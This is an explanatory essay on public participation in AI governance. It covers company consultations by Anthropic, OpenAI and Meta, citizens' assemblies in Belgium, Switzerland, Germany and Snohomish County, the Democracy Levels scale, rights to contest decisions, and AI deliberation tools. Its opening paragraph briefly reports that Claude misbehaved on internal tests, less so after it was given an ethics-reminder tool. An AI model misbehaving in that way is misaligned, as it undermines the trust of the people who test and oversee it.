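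Anthropic has since consulted more widely. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions in 2026 with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In one session, scholars discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests, although Anthropic does not yet know whether the reminder or the pause to call the tool made the difference.

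This is a good example of outsiders giving a company an idea it might not have had. But it was a consultation with invited experts, and Anthropic says only that such conversations "might inform" the constitution.

### Is participation only for show?

Critics of these exercises can point out that the company chooses the question. *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta's page on its second forum, lists the question "How should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences to users?" The wording assumes that agents should provide such experiences. The forum's results broadly supported personalised AI, which is also in Meta's commercial interest. None of the companies asked whether to release a model at all or how to share the profits. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address a company's organisational or governance decisions, and worry that it could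 distract people from those decisions.

Companies can also ignore what the public tells them, which in Bovens's terms is participation without accountability. But Anthropic and CIP published the anonymised votes and the code for analysing them, and OpenAI published its data and named areas where it had not followed participants' wishes. Outsiders can use this material to criticise the companies, which they could not do if the consultations had been private. It would therefore be unfair to say that these consultations were just for show. Meta is much more open to that criticism because its account of how it uses its results is vague.

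The samples' narrowness is a more serious problem than their size. A truly random sample of 1,000 people can estimate a national opinion to within about three percentage points, but these samples were not truly random. Anthropic's left out people who knew nothing about generative AI, and OpenAI's left out people who could not read English. Recruiting 10,000 participants in the same way would still leave them out. However, the usual alternative is a few of the developer's employees, who are an even narrower sample.

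*Alignment as Jurisprudence* raises a different problem, that the collective process involves a kind of majority rule. Polis's score protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough statements to form their own opinion group. Suppose people with a disability make up 5% of each of two opinion groups, and all of them oppose a principle that everyone else supports. Support in each group is then 95%, and the principle scores 0.90, far above Anthropic's cutoff.

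A majority can also support ideas that would weaken its own control. In the Global Dialogues, 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. Developers can set limits that no vote can change, and OpenAI says it is less likely to accept public proposals about its highest-ranking rules. But the developer then decides which rights deserve protection, and rules written by employees do not necessarily serve minorities better than rules written by the public. In the 2023 experiment, the public's principles put more emphasis on disability than Anthropic's did, and they produced the less biased model.

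The remaining objection is that broad principles may barely affect a model's behaviour. *C3AI* cites research by Kundu and colleagues, who found that a few general principles can make a model relatively harmless but that specific ones are better at controlling the details of its behaviour. Polis tends to select general statements, because people who agree on little else can still agree that a chatbot should be respectful. A developer has to decide how sure a chatbot must be before it tells someone with a tight chest to call an ambulance, and people would probably disagree about that even though almost everyone would vote for accurate medical advice.

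The bias results suggest that even general principles can have some effect. For finer decisions, asking people to rank answers, as OpenAI did, seems more promising than asking them to vote on principles. A developer could have participants discuss and rank answers to a few hundred medical cases, publish the resulting rule and hold back some cases for testing. Researchers with query access could then give those cases to the old and new versions of the chatbot to see whether the public's advice had changed its answers.

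## Citizens' assemblies, the right to contest, and who has the final say

When Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta consulted the public, each company chose the question and decided what to do with the answers. Governments, parliaments and universities have also started consulting people about AI, usually through a mini-public, a small group chosen by lot to resemble a population. Larger mini-publics are often called citizens' assemblies. Members study an issue for several days and then make recommendations, and the relevant authority is supposed to reply.

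### How a mini-public works

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, which the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union describes in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). The organisers invited 16,200 people, and 1,170 (about 7%) signed up. From these they selected 60, using quotas for characteristics such as region, language, age, sex and social background.

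The organisers deliberately departed from the makeup of the population in two ways. They aimed for a third of members to be aged 16 to 25, because many people of that age were about to vote in a European election for the first time. They also sent half the invitations to socially and economically disadvantaged people, who are less likely to accept. Each member received €320 for six days, along with meals and, if needed, childcare. All 60 turned up, and only three dropped out.

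The panel had to discuss how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years. On the first weekend, members tried out 15 uses of AI and questioned experts. On the second, they met in small groups to discuss subjects such as work, health and defence. On the third, experts commented on the draft, and the members revised it and voted on each of its nine messages.

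### Why 60 people are not a poll

Even a perfectly random group of 60 would be a poor way to measure public opinion. If a share *p* of the public supports a proposal, the margin of error for a random sample of *n* people is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 60, this is about 13 percentage points either way. If exactly half of all Belgians wanted a tax on robots, a random panel of 60 could easily contain from 23 to 37 supporters. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have a 30% chance of getting no seat, since 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30.

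Quotas can make an assembly more representative on the characteristics that organisers measure, but its members are still volunteers. For a Swiss assembly in November 2025, organisers wrote to 7,000 people in the French-speaking part of the country. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 734 answered a survey and 177 of those were willing to attend for four days. People with a university-level education made up 44% of respondents and 49% of volunteers, while those who placed themselves clearly on the political right made up 11% of respondents and 7% of volunteers. A weighted draw for the 40 seats raised the right's share to 8% and reduced the graduates' share to 38%. The draw could not correct for any unusual interest in AI among the volunteers, or for the reasons that about 9 in 10 people did not answer the survey.

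Members' opinions also change during the process, as the organisers intend. An assembly gives some idea of what people might think after hearing and debating evidence, whereas a poll measures what they think now. In Belgium, members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The Swiss members also became more favourable to AI. Whoever chooses the evidence therefore has a lot of influence over the result.

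### Did the organisers steer the Belgian panel?

In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) accuse the Belgian organisers of using citizens to make existing policy look popular. Petit and Oleart attended all three weekends and found that the panel's more than 40 experts came largely from research, consulting and business. Trade unions and critical digital rights groups were missing. When a member pointed out that a discussion of AI in war had covered Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI, a moderator interrupted and moved on to someone else.

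According to Petit and Oleart, the organisers thought members had been very critical of AI in the early sessions, so they changed the selection of experts for the last weekend to "re-balance" this. The rise in trust is therefore hard to interpret. Members may have trusted AI more because they understood it better, or because the organisers had set out to reassure them.

The panel's conclusions, however, were less tame than the accusation suggests. Members suggested a robot tax to pay for retraining and called AI monopolies a possible danger to democracy, although Petit and Oleart describe the economic proposals as dominated by private investment and low taxes. According to Press Club Brussels Europe, EU policy did not sufficiently address the members' concerns about deepfakes and the environment. Future organisers could avoid much of the suspicion by letting groups with opposing views each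 nominate some of the experts.

### What the authorities did with the advice

Belgium's Prime Minister thanked the panel and told its members, "Now it is up to us to continue the work", according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Citizen's panel on AI issues*. The organisers had asked for a broad vision instead of recommendations, so there was little specific for him to accept or reject. EU negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act two months before the panel first met.

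| Mini-public | Members | Subject | Link to the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, England, 2023 | 11 | The UK's AI Safety Summit and the public events around it | None; a campaign group convened it |
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 | AI's future in Europe | The government convened it to inspire EU strategy |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | AI in society | None; universities convened it |
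| North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany, 2026 | 78 | AI and digital help for older people | The state parliament promised a debate |
| Snohomish County, United States, 2026 | 40 | The county's own use of AI | The county council promised a response |

After a week of talking to experts and following the summit, the People's Panel, the smallest of these groups, put a global governing body for AI at the top of its recommendations (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). This was the largest demand any of the groups made. The British government had not commissioned the panel and could not have created such a body alone. The panel later continued its work with Public Voices in AI, a research project on public attitudes, according to UKAIRS.

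The Swiss assembly proposed a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI providers, and a tax on providers that cause lasting job losses. Its organisers describe the proposals as a basis for further discussion, so nobody is obliged to act on them.

Narrower questions produced advice that is easier to act on. In North Rhine-Westphalia, assembly members proposed a chatbot that would answer questions about long-term care and submit applications to the relevant agencies and insurers. They wanted local staff, such as neighbourhood nurses, to support it. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*, the whole state parliament would debate the proposals before sending them to a committee.

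Snohomish County, near Seattle, held a civic assembly on AI policy after media reports about local officials using ChatGPT. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* describes it as the first in America. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reported that some members arrived wanting the county to use no AI, while others feared that it would fall behind. A proposal needed 80% support, so nine of the 40 members could block it. Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed* (2026) reported that 35 of more than 50 proposals passed, including one to disclose when AI is used to answer emails.

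The council had agreed beforehand to respond to the assembly, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. According to the Daily Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*, it was expected to explain which proposals it would carry out, which it would not, and why. This is a modest promise, but it means the council cannot file the report without responding to it.

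### From advice to authority

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale called the Democracy Levels. It grades how much power over a decision has passed from a "unilateral authority", such as a company or agency, to a democratic process. They took the idea partly from the levels used for self-driving cars, which grade how much of the driving has passed from the human to the machine. Here is how the levels might apply to a rule about when a chatbot must send someone to hospital:

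| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| L0 | The developer writes the rule alone |
| L1 | An assembly gives advice, and the developer does what it likes with it |
| L2 | An assembly writes a rule that the developer adopts unless it uses a veto procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | An assembly writes a rule that the developer must adopt if it is feasible |
| L4 | Binding assemblies meet automatically, for example before every major release |
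| L5 | Public bodies also decide when assemblies meet and how they work |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's 2023 public constitution at about L1, because the votes informed a model but Anthropic decided how to use them. If Anthropic had fixed its rules for editing and rejecting statements in advance, the exercise could have reached L2. Meta's Oversight Board is at L4 for its rulings on individual posts, because they regularly bind the company. Its wider policy advice is only at L1.

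A high level does not make a process democratic. The Oversight Board, for example, was not designed to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues assess quality separately, asking, for example, whether members are representative and well informed and whether anyone could manipulate the result. They warn that an organisation that moves up the levels too quickly may bind itself to a badly made decision. If the Belgian panel had been at L3, the choice of experts for its last weekend would have mattered far more.

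All five mini-publics in the earlier table belong at L1, even though Snohomish's council promised to respond and the Swiss politicians promised nothing. The scale would be more useful with a step between L1 and L2 for authorities that must give reasons when they reject advice, because a duty to explain is a large part of accountability in Bovens's terms.

Some proposals would make assemblies permanent, so that politicians could not avoid an awkward question by never convening one. Mehr Demokratie's *The citizens' assembly that is here to stay* reports that South Korea wrote a standing citizens' assembly on climate into law in April 2026. A report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing assembly on AI for the UK. An Irish parliamentary committee has also called for an assembly on AI, first in its interim report,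 covered in SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*, and again in June, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI.

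The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving mini-publics this kind of power. As Petit and Oleart explain, Lafont thinks it would require everyone who was not selected to defer blindly to the few who were. People who were not selected could not vote the members out either. One answer is a referendum, which gives voters the final say. In British Columbia in 2005, a citizens' assembly's proposal for a new voting system went to a referendum, and 57.7% of voters supported it, just short of the 60% it needed. Referendums would be far too slow for most decisions about a chatbot, but they might suit a rare and important one, such as whether to ban a use of AI.

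### The power to object afterwards

An assembly usually disbands once it has reported. If a rule later harms people nobody had considered, they need a way to reopen the decision. The legal scholars Tegan Cohen and Nicolas Suzor argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that companies and governments have paid too little attention to the power to contest decisions and too much to orderly consultation. They think consultation can protect the public interest only if people also have a right to object.

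The argument for letting people contest decisions starts from the fact that the public interest has no settled definition. A majority may not notice a threat that affects only a minority, and a group seeking consensus may hide that some people were left out. A general-purpose model affects different people as new uses appear, so even a perfectly chosen panel would go out of date. If people can contest a decision later, its makers do not have to foresee everyone it will affect.

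Cohen and Suzor want people to be able to object collectively, because few have the time or money to do it alone. A patients' association with 300 reports of bad asthma advice can show a pattern that a single patient can't see. Existing appeal procedures mostly deal with individual complaints, and courts often require proof that each person suffered a concrete injury. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* suggests letting public interest groups take part in audits and negotiate rules with developers. It also suggests public incident databases and a right to request information from companies, similar to freedom-of-information laws.

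Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which unlawfully demanded repayments from people on welfare, shows how such pressure can build. Individual complaints, a whistleblower, press coverage, class actions, an ombudsman and several Senate inquiries all helped expose it before a Royal Commission investigated. Cohen and Suzor want several channels because no single one was enough.

Robodebt also shows the weakness of objecting afterwards, because people had spent years paying debts they did not owe. Some decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, cannot be reversed, so the public needs a say before they are made. A developer can change a chatbot's medical advice many times a year, so a standing right to object is probably more useful there than a single consultation.

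Contestation also favours people who are already organised. Cohen and Suzor acknowledge that companies listen more to groups that bring in revenue, and that some objectors act in bad faith. They propose objective criteria for deciding which groups can bring a challenge, so that a company cannot invite only the critics it likes.

Formal power to overrule a company's leaders is not enough either. In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him under pressure from staff and investors. Cohen and Suzor point out that the board had not given clear and persuasive reasons for the dismissal, so the decision looked arbitrary to outsiders. They would prefer several partly independent bodies that check one another and have to explain their decisions, with people who raise problems protected from dismissal.

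### Can AI help more people deliberate?

Assemblies are small partly because discussion needs facilitators and someone has to combine hundreds of comments into one text. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested whether a language model could do some of this work. They named their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about reaching agreement through reasoned discussion.

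Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a political question. One model drafted several statements that might express common ground, while another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then simulated an election among the drafts, using the predicted rankings as votes. Members read the winning statement and criticised it, and the system used their criticisms to write a revised version.

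The study's 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process than before. The researchers repeated the exercise with a virtual citizens' assembly that resembled the British population. Both majority opinion and minority criticisms influenced the machine's revised statements.

However, the human mediators were ordinary participants, so the results do not show that the machine can outperform a professional facilitator. Members also exchanged written text through the system instead of talking, so they could not question an expert or persuade each other in person. The machine did not check the facts behind their opinions. If an assembly on AI used it, members would have to trust a mediator built by Google DeepMind, whose parent company has a large interest in the outcome.

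McKinney, in *Integrating artificial intelligence into citizens assemblies*, identifies 11 ways to use AI in an assembly, but even simple uses can fail. The Belgian panel tried using AI to transcribe and summarise some of its discussions, and Petit and Oleart describe the transcription as unsuccessful.

*AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, introduced in November 2026, that helps individuals read and question laws about AI. The tool combines a library of 3,653 policy documents with a chatbot that links its answers to passages in them. Users can ask for an explanation from the viewpoint of, say, a policymaker or a philosopher, and can draft changes to a bill.

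On 360 test questions, the system found an average of 83.0% of the passages needed for an answer, compared with 80.5% for the best alternative. That is a small improvement, and the system still missed about one relevant passage in six. On a different benchmark, where it did not have to find the right documents first, it scored 99.1%. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to be in finding the right law, which is also hard for members of the public.

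Gaikwad and colleagues then gave AI-Voyager to 24 people who knew little about two AI bills. When asked what they would change, the participants mostly wanted to know how the bills would work in practice, such as what they covered and who would enforce them, which are useful questions for any legislator. But participants treated citations as a sign of reliability and rarely opened them. If AI-Voyager misdescribed a bill to an assembly, many members would probably believe it.

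### Is wider participation a good idea?

People disagree about "democratising AI" partly because they use the phrase to mean different things. *Democratising AI* (Seger et al., 2023) distinguishes four meanings: letting more people use AI, letting more people help develop it, sharing its profits more widely, and giving more people influence over how it is governed. These aims can conflict. Releasing a model's weights lets many more people use and adapt it, but the release is undemocratic in the governance sense if the public would have voted against it.

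In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes wider participation in governance. He argues that the case for it is weak because participation does not answer a real need for legitimacy, and that it duplicates existing institutions. Participation also takes time and money, which can itself cause injustice, and participants may overlook important moral problems. He thinks it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to demand it. He would rather make the agencies and officials who already govern AI more democratic.

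His point about duplication is persuasive in the case of a chatbot that misses asthma attacks. A medical regulator can hire doctors, demand evidence and order changes, and an assembly can do none of this. Legislators, unlike assembly members, are also elected by millions of people, who can vote them out.

Most assemblies do not compete with that mandate, though, because they only advise. Maarten Demarsin, one of the Belgian organisers, told Democracy Technologies that the aim "is not to replace the role of legislators". Ovadya and colleagues add that companies make decisions faster than governments can regulate them, and that politicians sometimes want to concentrate power for themselves. The second point applies especially to chatbots' answers about politics. Few people would want a government to decide what ChatGPT says about the opposition, or want OpenAI to decide it alone. Members of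 an assembly are chosen by lot, so they do not have to win an election or sell a product.

The objection that citizens lack expertise is stronger for some questions than for others. When the Belgian panel voted on its economic message, some members said they did not know enough about the subject, and they were probably right. An assembly could not judge whether an interpretability method works. But deciding how many false alarms to accept to catch one more heart attack takes values as well as knowledge, and doctors have no special authority over values. Al Hleileh, a technology executive who spoke to the Snohomish assembly, told Mehr Demokratie that members asked what happens to their data when a supplier is sold and who is accountable when an algorithm influences a decision. Government staff usually talk to him about procurement schedules.

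Time is a harder problem, because an assembly that judged one version of a model would often report after that version had been replaced. The German assembly took about ten weeks, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 was current for only ten weeks. It makes more sense to give assemblies questions that still matter from one version to the next, such as when a chatbot should alert somebody about a suicidal user. Himmelreich's concern about the burden on participants also remains. The Belgian members received €320, or about €53 a day, far less than most of them could earn at work.

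### Which public should decide?

Snohomish could easily work out whom to invite, because a county council answers to the county's residents. A foundation model has users in almost every country, and it also affects people who have never used it, such as an illustrator whose clients have switched to an image generator. Limiting seats to users would exclude the illustrator, and limiting them to people from a US developer's home country would let Americans decide how a chatbot talks to Nigerians. If a global assembly allocated 100 seats by population, India would get about 18, the United States four and Belgium most likely none.

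*Participation in the age of foundation models* (Suresh et al., 2024) concludes that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape a model intended for every purpose. People can give useful opinions about a hospital's triage chatbot because they can picture the patients and the mistakes. When asked about a model that might do anything, they tend to fall back on general principles such as fairness.

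They propose moving most participation up from the foundation model. At the "surface", people affected by an application would help decide how it works. Between the surface and the foundation they add a "subfloor", where people involved in one field, such as clinical care or journalism, would agree on shared rules, data and technical tools. Patients and doctors in Belgium could set standards for every medical chatbot used there, whichever model it ran on, without having to agree with patients in India. Hospitals could then refuse to buy products that did not meet those standards.

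This solves much of the problem for decisions about how people use a model, but it does not help with decisions that developers make once for everybody, such as whether to release the weights or how fast to build more powerful models. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for handing over a decision is strongest when it imposes substantial burdens on others who cannot easily opt out. The pace of AI development fits that description very well, so the case for involving a global public is strongest for the decisions where assembling one is hardest.

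Supporters of a global process are first seeking an advisory role. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to connect local assemblies with global deliberation and make both part of international AI governance. Landemore's assembly would have a more ambitious task, but it would be independent of governments and so lack their powers. It could recommend that developers slow down, but only the governments of the countries where they operate could force them to.
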